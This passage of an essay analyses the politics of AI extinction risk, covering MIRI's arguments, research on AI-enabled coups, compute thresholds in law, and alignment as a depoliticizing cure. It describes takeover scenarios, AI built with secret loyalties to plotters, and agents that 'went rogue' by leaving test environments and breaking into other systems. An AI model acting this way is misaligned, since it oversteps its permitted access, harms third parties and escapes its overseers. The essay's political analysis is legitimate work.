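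In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, argue that the subject of extinction suits the companies. They describe an "illusion of neutrality" in which people who concentrate on extinction, which almost everyone agrees is bad, can avoid the trade-offs that democracies have to argue about. They add that the danger doesn't threaten business in the near term, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and won't matter to anyone if it doesn't. This explains well why the companies risked little by signing, but it doesn't explain why some people want the companies to stop, since a ban would end the business long before any catastrophe did.

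### The claim that it doesn't matter who builds it

The fullest version of the universal claim comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization in Berkeley, California, that has studied alignment for two decades. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI argues that a superintelligence with almost any goal would want resources and control. Without needing to hate people, it would give them no more thought than builders give the crabgrass on a construction site. It might use up the air, water and sunlight they live on, or build so much machinery that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Neither mechanism would spare the rich or the country that built the system. In MIRI's view, the superintelligence would control whoever built it, and everyone dies "whether it's built by a private company or by a military", in a democracy or a dictatorship.

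Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, put the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they respond to the question *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They write that the operators at Chernobyl neglected their safety manuals, but had a reactor that physicists understood. AI engineers have no such manual, they argue, because nobody understands the inside of their systems well enough to write one, so a builder's good intentions make no difference: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

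Elsewhere on the site, under *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the advice to campaign on job losses or the water that data centres use. They accept that job losses are a real issue, but think it dishonest to use them as a stand-in for the danger they fear, and doubt that the remedies would stop anyone from building superintelligence. They write that "at some point, as human beings," people have to start talking about the threat. Both reasons are fair, but rejecting the advice still moves the discussion away from subjects on which people's interests visibly differ.

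In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared who wins and who loses in MIRI's *The Problem* and in manifestos by the investor Marc Andreessen and by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalized communities. They found that essentially all of humanity loses in MIRI's account, whereas DAIR wants to redistribute power from some groups to others. They also read MIRI as expecting whoever controls a superintelligence to have great power in the short term. That reading is hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that nobody would control it.

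MIRI, however, does treat the AI industry as an opponent. It describes the industry's alignment work as minimal and says it often seems to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation", and it wants a worldwide ban on what the companies are trying to build. That is a dispute over a choice, so it counts against the first sign of post-politics. Humanity is therefore the threatened party both in a sentence that chief executives signed and in a programme that would shut down their main project. People who say that everyone is threatened may or may not name an adversary.

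### Schmitt and Rancière on speaking for humanity

The classic objection to speaking for humanity comes from Carl Schmitt, the jurist from whom Mouffe takes her idea of the enemy. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that a group exists politically only if it could have an enemy. Humanity has none, "at least not on this planet", because an enemy is still a human being. For Schmitt, a state that claims to fight for humanity is using a universal term against a particular opponent. It casts its opponents as outlaws from the human race, which makes the war crueller. He summed this up as "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", adapting a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

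Schmitt joined the Nazi party the following year, but Mouffe uses his argument for other ends. According to Smoleński, in *Chantal Mouffe vs. Carl Schmitt*, she uses the line about cheating to expose particular interests disguised as universal values. Mouffe applied the idea to proposals for a democratic world order. In a passage quoted in Hansen's *Multipolarity or cosmopolitanism?* (2014), she wrote that such an order could only mean the rule of a dominant power that identified its own interests with humanity's and would treat "any disagreement as an illegitimate challenge" to its leadership.

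Two cases in AI come close to what they feared. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. If people accept that the company's project is humanity's project, anyone who opposes it seems to oppose a benefit to everyone. The other case is Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcement. He wrote in Time in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, which would be force in the name of humanity against particular people in a particular country. He wasn't disguising one state's interest, since he wanted his proposed ban to bind every government and military, including those of the United States. But the states able to carry out the strikes would still decide which data centres were rogue.

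Schmitt's suspicion is too general, though, and he supplies a counterexample himself. He writes that the eighteenth-century humanitarian idea of humanity was a polemical denial of aristocratic privilege. People who appealed to it were openly starting a conflict with the aristocracy. Schmitt is more useful a few pages later, when he asks who would hold the "frightening power" of a single economic and technical organization that covered the whole world. He dismisses the hope that things would then administer themselves. For superintelligence, MIRI would answer that the machine holds the power, a possibility Schmitt didn't consider.

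Rancière worries about what happens to people when others speak for them as victims. In a 2004 essay, "Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?", he argued that human rights had become the rights of people unable to exercise them, such as refugees and the victims of ethnic wars. Rich countries send them rights along with medicine and clothes, then claim a right to intervene on their behalf. The victims matter as bodies in danger, but nobody has to answer anything they say. If this is extended to AI, a few hundred signatories speak for some eight billion people, who enter the argument as those who will die.

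The same essay contains an example that works the other way. In 1791 the French playwright Olympe de Gouges wrote that a woman who has the right to mount the scaffold must also have the right to mount the speaker's platform. The revolutionaries treated women as men's equals when they executed them for political crimes, and de Gouges argued that this equality entitled women to take part in government too. Anyone whom a superintelligence might kill could likewise ask why the people risking everyone's lives should be the only ones to decide whether to take the risk. Rancière doesn't apply the example to technology, but it implies that a danger to everyone can be grounds for a political claim.

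### A shared loss and separate interests

In climate politics, describing everyone as a victim is misleading because the harm is so unequal. The 2022 floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people, though the country emits less than one percent of the world's greenhouse gases. *Calamity Theory*, a critique of the philosophy of existential risk, extends this objection to all existential risks. It argues that philosophers who discuss humanity in the abstract overlook how racism, colonialism and poverty expose some people to far more danger than others, and that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering".

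The objection goes too far when applied to extinction. If MIRI is right about how a superintelligence would behave, a more equal society that built one would die just as quickly, and no privileged group would survive to benefit. Lohmann's hedge fund manager and hotel cleaner would then be in the same position. The objection applies better to existential risks short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, because some people would benefit from them.

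Even a perfectly equal loss doesn't give people the same interest, because they may stand to gain very different amounts if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that someone would gain G from advanced AI if it turns out well and lose L in a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe has probability p. Going ahead is worthwhile for that person if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which rearranges to p < G / (G + L).

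In this illustration, L is 1,000 for everyone, since everyone would die. A builder who would gain 100 accepts any risk below 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent. A citizen who would gain 5, from cheaper services and better medicine, accepts only a risk below 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured the real values. The table shows the expected result for the builder and the citizen if building goes ahead, at three levels of risk, with not building counted as zero.

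| Probability of catastrophe | Builder (G = 100) | Citizen (G = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +97.8 | +3.0 |
| 2% | +78.0 | −15.1 |
| 12% | −32.0 | −115.6 |

At a 2 percent risk, the builder wants to go ahead and the citizen wants to stop, even though they agree on the facts, would lose exactly the same thing, and are both being rational. A larger loss doesn't end the disagreement. If L is 1,000,000, the thresholds fall to about 0.01 percent and 0.0005 percent, but the builder still accepts about twenty times as much risk as the citizen.

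Changing the gains does bring them into agreement. The citizen would accept a 2 percent risk if the gain rose from 5 to a little over 20, for instance because the public owned a share of the companies. So how much risk people will accept depends partly on who gets the profits. Even someone who cares only about extinction would have to take a position on ownership to say how much risk society should run.

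The example is greatly simplified. Real people don't divide neatly into builders and citizens. A patient with a fatal illness might gain more from rapid medical research than any shareholder, and accept more risk than either group. Companies also compete, and one that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway will count only the danger its own project adds. It may therefore take part in a race whose total danger is far above 9.1 percent.

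People also disagree about p, which affects the argument more. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene soon. At 90 percent, the builder in the example would need to gain more than 9,000, nine times the value of what everyone stands to lose, so the builder and the citizen would both refuse. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, once said he would tell governments that there was a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years, which is only just above the highest risk the builder would accept. Humanity has a common interest in stopping if the risk is high enough, but at lower levels people's interests conflict even though they share the danger.

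### If nobody could control it

MIRI could reply that the example assumes gains that will never exist. If nobody can steer a superintelligence, nobody will profit from owning one, and G is zero for both the builder and the citizen. Both thresholds then fall to zero and no longer conflict. On this view, there is no point in arguing over who should control a superintelligence.

The reply is valid if control is impossible, and it weakens as control becomes more likely. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their central thesis is unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, all of which are open questions. If there were a 5 percent chance that somebody could control a superintelligence, who that would be would matter a twentieth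 as much as if control were certain. It would still matter more than the outcome of most elections, because it could make the difference between a free society and a permanent dictatorship.

Some people who take superintelligence just as seriously reach the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, so the survival of "the free world" depends on staying ahead of China. Aschenbrenner and MIRI agree about how powerful the technology would be, but their politics differ largely because they disagree on the technical question of whether its builders could make it obey them. Anyone unsure of the answer has to worry about both extinction and who controls the technology.

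When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the topics included who should be trusted to steer a superintelligence even if researchers had solved alignment.

The timing of the gains is also a problem for the reply. Companies can earn money and influence before superintelligence exists, because they sell the weaker systems that come first and raise capital on the promise of later ones. An executive can collect these gains for years even if the last system kills everyone. In this respect, Oldenburg and Papyshev's remark about short-term power describes the industry better than it describes MIRI's text.

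Even if controlling a superintelligence were completely impossible, somebody would still decide whether to build it. MIRI compares superintelligence to a global suicide bomb. It matters who may set off such a bomb, even though there is no point in asking who should own it. At present, the decision to build rests mostly with a handful of companies, within whatever limits governments set. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch", which would include tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a few monitored sites and settling a chain of command for a shutdown, which somebody would have to head. In 2025 MIRI also drafted an international agreement for this purpose.

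The question would return when people had to decide whether to lift the ban. MIRI wants a halt at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. If scientists one day agreed that the risk had fallen to 2 percent, the builder and the citizen would know p but still disagree about whether to go ahead. De Gouges's argument would give the citizen a claim to a say in that decision, but it wouldn't settle how much weight the citizen's answer should have.

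### Research on human power grabs

Some risk research assumes that somebody will be in control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-enabled coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

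The mechanism depends on a weakness of every ruler so far. As the three researchers point out in the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and some of those people may refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
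- Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then adopt and trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

An AI that reliably does what its operators want would solve what MIRI sees as the central problem, but it would also be the perfect subordinate for a plotter. Progress on alignment therefore makes the question of whom the system obeys more urgent.

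The two dangers may also add to each other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A human coup would then be a good opportunity for a misaligned AI. The commenter added that if the plotters did end up in charge, it would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

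Worries of this kind are common enough to appear in surveys of the research. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the large-scale dangers described in 86 documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. These include loss of control over AI and the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of whoever has AI. The survey covers much more than extinction, and it records what academics discuss but doesn't assess how plausible each danger is. Even so, its findings make it hard to maintain that researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI see only a single threatened humanity.

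*AI-enabled coups* partly passes Mouffe's test. Davidson and his co-authors identify possible adversaries by the positions they hold, and Altman and Hassabis, whose names are among those at the top of the 2023 statement, lead AI projects of the kind they have in mind. But a coup is an illegitimate seizure of power, so a company that came to dominate the economy by selling a better product would not have staged one, even though it might end up with much the same power. Žižek would say that the researchers are protecting the existing order from usurpers while leaving its owners in place.

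The check they describe also matters for Rancière's theory, though they don't discuss this. The people in his examples could withhold something their rulers needed. The plebeians walked out of Rome and the Polish strikers stopped the shipyards, and in both cases the rulers had to talk to them to get them back. Rulers with a loyal AI workforce could let the strikers stay out. People without standing could still argue that they were equals, as de Gouges did, but they would have lost their most reliable way of making anyone listen.

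## AI as an outside enemy and computing power as its measure

In Swyngedouw's account, a humanity facing a common danger also needs an outside enemy, which in climate politics is excess carbon dioxide. A superintelligence fits this role better than a gas because it could have aims and act on them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* whether "we" should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Though nonhuman, such minds would come from inside society, because a small number of companies would build them. The letter's "we" groups the people who run those companies with everyone else.

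### Who acts when an AI goes rogue

People say an AI has "gone rogue" when it does something harmful that nobody told it to do. Suppose a company is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An engineer connects it to the internet, a manager decides that monitoring can wait, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to finish its task. "The AI went rogue" is a fair description of the break-in, but it omits the decisions to connect the agent and delay monitoring. People who don't hear about those decisions will ask why the machine misbehaved and hope for a better one, instead of asking who made the decisions and who should pay for the damage.

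In 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, discuss the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They argue that talk of autonomous, "rogue" agents recast OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks. Attention then moved away from the ordinary rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility.

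The agents' conduct was real, though, and OpenAI can be responsible for it even if nobody there intended it. Under English common law, a tiger's keeper had to pay for the harm it did after escaping, however careful the keeper had been. The rule was strict because tigers are wild, so the courts didn't need to show that the tiger had no will of its own. By the same reasoning, a company that warns that its products may become uncontrollable bears more responsibility when one of them does. Calling an agent "rogue" protects the company only if people treat the machine's independence as an excuse.

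### One word for many things

Luccioni and LaCroix trace the problem to the word "AI", which the organizers of a 1950s workshop at Dartmouth College adopted partly to attract funding. People now use it for individual programs, research methods, data centres and machines that nobody has built. No agreed definition covers all of these, and Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that they form a single kind of technology. A claim about one may therefore not apply to another.

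They think the confusion has political effects. They cite an interview in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted much more fossil fuel use within five years but told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs that help most with climate science are mainly small predictive models, whereas large language models are driving data centre construction. Because both are called AI, the benefits of the small programs seem to justify the energy the large ones use.

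They argue that public panic then turns this assortment of things into one independent agent. Opponents of the industry contribute to this with protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, as if a single enemy were responsible for all of it. Once people picture the danger as a machine that might escape control, the experts who could control it gain authority. Decisions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions become "matters of engineering rather than collective democratic choice". For example, a town that is asked to supply water to a data centre has to decide who should go without in a drought, but in a debate about controlling superintelligence the data centre is only equipment for training a safer model.

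This comes very close to Swyngedouw's argument about carbon dioxide, but Luccioni and LaCroix offer an interpretation and don't test whether people who fear rogue AI care less about water or wages. Some of their own examples count against their interpretation. They report that San Francisco and New York State halted data centre construction in 2026, so the public was fighting over infrastructure while warnings of extinction were common. They also call the reaction a "moral panic", a term for outrage far greater than the actual harm. In doing so, they assume that the fear of extinction is out of proportion, which is what the two sides dispute.

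Warnings about superintelligence also don't depend on "AI" meaning one thing. MIRI's argument concerns systems that could outplan humanity, not programs that read mammograms.

### Politics in the research on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the same tendency in academic writing. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for texts that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". After removing 45 duplicates, they had 188 entries. They checked these, mostly by their abstracts, kept 110 for closer reading, and then dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria. The final 81 papers were in English and dealt primarily with existential risk. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

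Bareis and colleagues asked, among other things, which political, economic and material conditions authors discussed in these papers. Building advanced AI takes investment, chips, data and a government that allows it, yet "almost no contribution" took such conditions into account. Most authors described AI as an agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues mention one paper, by Leggett, that explicitly addressed the interests and power of the big technology companies.

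Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to capitalism, which he describes as "a corporate market machine" whose only goal is a return on capital. The comparison includes companies but presents their decisions as the workings of a machine. An adversary in Mouffe's sense must be someone who defends a choice and could have made another, so neither a market that nobody steers nor a rogue AI qualifies.

The review is good evidence that academic specialists on existential risk wrote little about politics before late 2024. It is weaker evidence about the wider debate, since the researchers concede that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Their search also predates *AI-enabled coups*, the Forethought study of human power grabs. They mostly report their results with words like "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell whether three papers discussed politics or ten. Leaving out ownership isn't always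 a fault. An engineer writing about metal fatigue in aircraft wings doesn't need to discuss who owns the airline, but an author predicting how many aircraft will fly in 2050 does.

Bareis and colleagues also noticed how often authors put numbers on the future. One paper in the set estimates that language agents could cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. The reviewers think such figures look objective and give authority to whoever produces them. Regulators have also relied on a number, but theirs measures something that has physically happened or that a company has firmly planned.

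### Counting operations

That number is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many large language models they estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens, or chunks of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

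A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) would need about

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nine times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The same model would have fallen just short of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a US executive order of 2023 required companies to report to the government. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP, either below or above the US threshold.

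The European rule is still in force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators kept the figure of 10²⁵ when they revised the law in July 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. The American rule ended on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, when a new executive order revoked the old one, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

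A California law, SB 53, keeps the American figure, and campaigners for international limits have proposed their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of them set thresholds, and the level at which they would ban training altogether ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
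|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Covered |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed in 2025 | Not covered |
| Four international proposals | Bans above 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ | Not adopted | Banned under two, regulated under two |

The compute thresholds in the four proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, even though all four would ban some training outright. Engineers can say how much compute a model took to train, but where to set the threshold depends partly on how much danger people will accept and what they would give up to avoid it.

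### How compute differs from carbon dioxide

Measuring compute, like measuring carbon dioxide, lets officials turn a broad problem into a number they can write into law. The Commission counts every operation equally, much as climate policy treats every tonne of CO2 alike.

But CO2 itself warms the planet, whereas compute is only a sign of what a model may be able to do. The Commission's own examples show how loose this connection is. It would probably classify a language model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as a general-purpose model, but not a system trained with the same amount that could only transcribe speech or predict the weather. A tonne of CO2 has the same warming effect however efficiently the fuel is burned, but compute becomes a less reliable sign as developers find more efficient methods, because a model below the threshold can then do what once took far more calculation.

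Compute also hasn't become a commodity in the way emissions did, so Swyngedouw's complaint about carbon markets doesn't apply to it. Europe's threshold triggers legal duties, and a company above it can't escape them by buying another company's unused operations.

His idea of CO2 as a fetish only partly fits compute. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper supporting a global mechanism for pausing AI development, recommends it as "a pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". Officials who knowingly use a rough measure because they have nothing better before a model is released aren't deceiving themselves, though a critic might recognize the formula "I know well, but all the same" in these remarks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's research service,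 concluded that the alternatives score worse. The Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

### What the number leaves out

The Commission also allows companies to estimate compute from their hardware. A company multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 25,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the trillion-parameter model. The result is the same whether a private company or a public university owns the chips.

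The formula obscures labour in a similar way, because it counts people's work only as part of D. People wrote much of the text behind the 15 trillion tokens, and others, often on low pay, labelled examples or rated the model's answers.

The compute figure also covers only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked American order and a voluntary British code, and found that none of them imposes duties on inference, which means running a model after its training. The figure would be the same whether a hospital or a secret police force used the model. Inference can also make a model more capable. Ansari notes that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers, which would put the second model below the European threshold.

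A law doesn't have to rely on a single threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve closer attention. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, schools, credit and policing, where conflicts of interest are much easier to see.

According to the National Law Review, Europe's 2026 amendment postponed many of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, stayed on schedule. Critics who say that fear of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms could cite this as an example, but it doesn't show that such fear caused the delay. The Commission had argued that the technical standards for high-risk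 systems weren't ready, and companies had lobbied for more time. "Systemic risk" in the Act also covers much more than extinction.

### A threshold that singles out companies

Almost everyone burns fuel or buys something made with it, so it is easy to blame everyone for climate change. But very few organizations can train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that "only a few companies" can train at the frontier, and that each does so once or twice a year. Erben and colleagues see an advantage in compute rising with cost, because regulators can then concentrate on "the most resourced actors". They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

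The measure can therefore expose power as well as hide it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks, and each model on the list has a provider with owners and a head office. No comparable list could name everyone responsible for CO2 emissions. By the test drawn from Mouffe, a compute threshold at least identifies possible adversaries, even if the officials who wrote it did not intend to provoke conflict.

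How many parties a compute threshold covers depends on where it is set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in five years, and a fixed threshold that once covered a handful of models will cover many. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already considered 10²⁵ too broad and recommended 10²⁶. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Small firms and university departments own clusters of that size, so compute would then resemble CO2 in having thousands of responsible parties.

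*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European, American and British schemes all relied on developers to report their own computing power, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can therefore identify powerful developers only if those developers report honestly.

Luccioni and LaCroix also object that thresholds and licences may protect the largest laboratories by making it expensive to compete with them. This is more convincing for licences, because a threshold of 10²⁵ operations burdens large developers and spares small ones, except those trying to grow large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further than a threshold. Its proposal would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, and could make access to the newest chips depend on taking part. A government running this scheme would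 know exactly which developers held power over AI, but it would also help them keep that power.

California shows that legislators can argue over these numbers like any others. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's supporters made several changes to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Instead, a state department will recommend updates to the legislature every year, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change the threshold itself, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

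The revenue test makes a company's obligations under SB 53 depend on its own size as well as the size of its models. The law also sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. The plan is modest and leaves the companies' own data centres alone, but it puts public ownership into a law about catastrophic risk, which counts against the claim that changes in ownership are never among the options.

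### Alignment as a cure from within

Swyngedouw criticizes carbon trading because the remedy comes from inside the system that caused the problem. Alignment research is open to the same criticism. Much of it is done by the companies that build the most powerful models, and a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. If the research succeeds, the same owners will sell more of what they already make. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that social conflicts become technological puzzles, to be solved with "improved alignment and computational control".

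But technical failures would still happen under a different owner. A cooperative that trained an agent with a badly chosen goal would have the same trouble with it as OpenAI would. Chernobyl belonged to a socialist state, and its reactor's control rods had a dangerous design flaw. Soviet officials learned of the flaw three years before the accident but failed to warn the operators properly. Engineers had to fix the rods, but they could not have fixed the secrecy, which was a political failure.

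Political movements can also demand technical work. In the 1960s, American carmakers preferred to blame accidents on bad drivers. Ralph Nader and other campaigners insisted that the cars were unsafe, and in 1966 Congress created federal safety standards. Describing the deaths as an engineering problem shifted responsibility from the public to the manufacturers. Similarly, someone who demands that a company prove its agents safe before release is asking for more alignment research but also challenging the company's right to decide alone.

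Alignment depoliticizes AI when the company alone decides how much safety is enough. Suppose engineers have correctly measured that an agent leaves its permitted environment once in 10,000 tasks. If the company runs a million tasks a day, the agent will intrude on other people's systems about 100 times a day. Researchers may be able to halve that number, but they have no special expertise in whether 50 would be acceptable. The company gains from every task the agent completes, while the owners of those systems bear much of the harm and may never have agreed to the risk.

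## Expert warnings and appeals to those in power

Forecasters have no authority to decide how much extinction risk is acceptable, just as engineers have no authority to decide how many intrusions by an AI agent are acceptable. In Swyngedouw's account of climate politics, scientists certify the facts and campaigners turn them into demands on ministers and executives, who keep the power they already had.

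A warning about AI usually combines a forecast, a judgment that the risk is too high, a choice of remedy, and a choice of who enforces it. Expertise supports the forecast much better than the other three, but readers who see all four in one paragraph may trust them equally.

In 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe, began throwing out steam and ash. Volcanologists quarrelled in public about whether a large eruption was coming. The prefect, appointed by the government in Paris, ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and many stayed away for months. The large eruption never came. Better instruments might have improved the forecast, but they couldn't have shown what chance of death justified emptying the farms and schools, whether people should have been free to stay, or why a prefect should decide instead of the islanders.

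Forecasts of AI risk are themselves partly a matter of judgment. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction range from near zero to above 90 percent. Whether a given chance is too high depends on what people stand to gain, as with the builder and the citizen who disagreed about a 2 percent risk. Remedies also raise questions of both fact and value. Researchers can study whether a six-month pause would make later systems safer, but not whether the added safety is worth delaying new medicines by six months. Choosing who enforces the remedy is the most political question, because a company that polices itself, a national regulator and an international inspectorate could all act on the same forecast but leave very different people in charge.

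Experts can still recommend remedies, as doctors did with cigarettes. Swyngedouw's complaint applies when they or their audience treat the recommendation as part of the finding.

### Forecasts that allow one remedy

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR on four dimensions: the future each describes, its view of social groups and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and how far it presents the outcome as something people can still change. On the last dimension, they concluded that all three present AI's course as largely fixed. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR expects existing inequalities to get worse.

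"Fixed" is too strong, because Oldenburg and Papyshev add that the future is predetermined only if "left unchecked". An engineer who warns that a dam will burst unless somebody repairs it is not a fatalist. The paper's better point is that each text offers only one remedy: a worldwide halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and organizing from below for DAIR. Each text presents its remedy as being as certain as its forecast, so readers don't get to compare a halt with, say, strict liability or public ownership. Andreessen offers a single remedy even though he expects no apocalypse, so dropping the talk of extinction wouldn't necessarily bring other options into the discussion.

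The study draws on one text from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. They would prefer governments to start from observed harms, try out rules on a small scale and revise them, with public forums to judge the results. But learning from experience works badly for an accident that can happen only once. They acknowledge this objection and leave open whether AI is such a case.

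*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) draws on a larger sample of 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, including computer scientists, investors and journalists. Most of the texts date from the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics of both, and three presented several views. The researchers treat "AI" as what the German historian Reinhart Koselleck called a mobilizing concept, a word that people use as if describing the future while trying to bring it about.

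Garibay-Petersen and her colleagues identify four themes in commentary on AI. Commentators compare machine with human intelligence and speak of a single humanity that AI affects equally. They describe AI as an agent to which people can only react. They take a particular economic order for granted, with enthusiasts favouring unregulated competition and catastrophists favouring rules against existential threats but not against more ordinary ones. They also describe change as so fast and certain that somebody must act at once. This last theme best explains why warnings end up as appeals to the powerful. Parliaments and public consultations are slow, so an emergency favours whoever looks ready to respond, and in AI that tends to be the companies and the officials who work with them. Garibay-Petersen and her colleagues call the result a "depoliticising political mechanism", because commentators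 make AI a public issue while taking decisions about it away from the public.

Their claim that short timelines are technically unfounded is out of date. It rested on the poor performance of GPT-4 and similar models at arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems, and later models have overcome those limits. Their political argument still holds, because even someone who accepts the shortest timeline has to choose a remedy and decide who enforces it. They also say that catastrophists have tended to favour regulation that suits their own interests, but this doesn't fit Yudkowsky, whom they quote, because he wants a ban. Because they chose the texts by hand, the sample can illustrate these habits but can't show how common they are.

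### The pause letter

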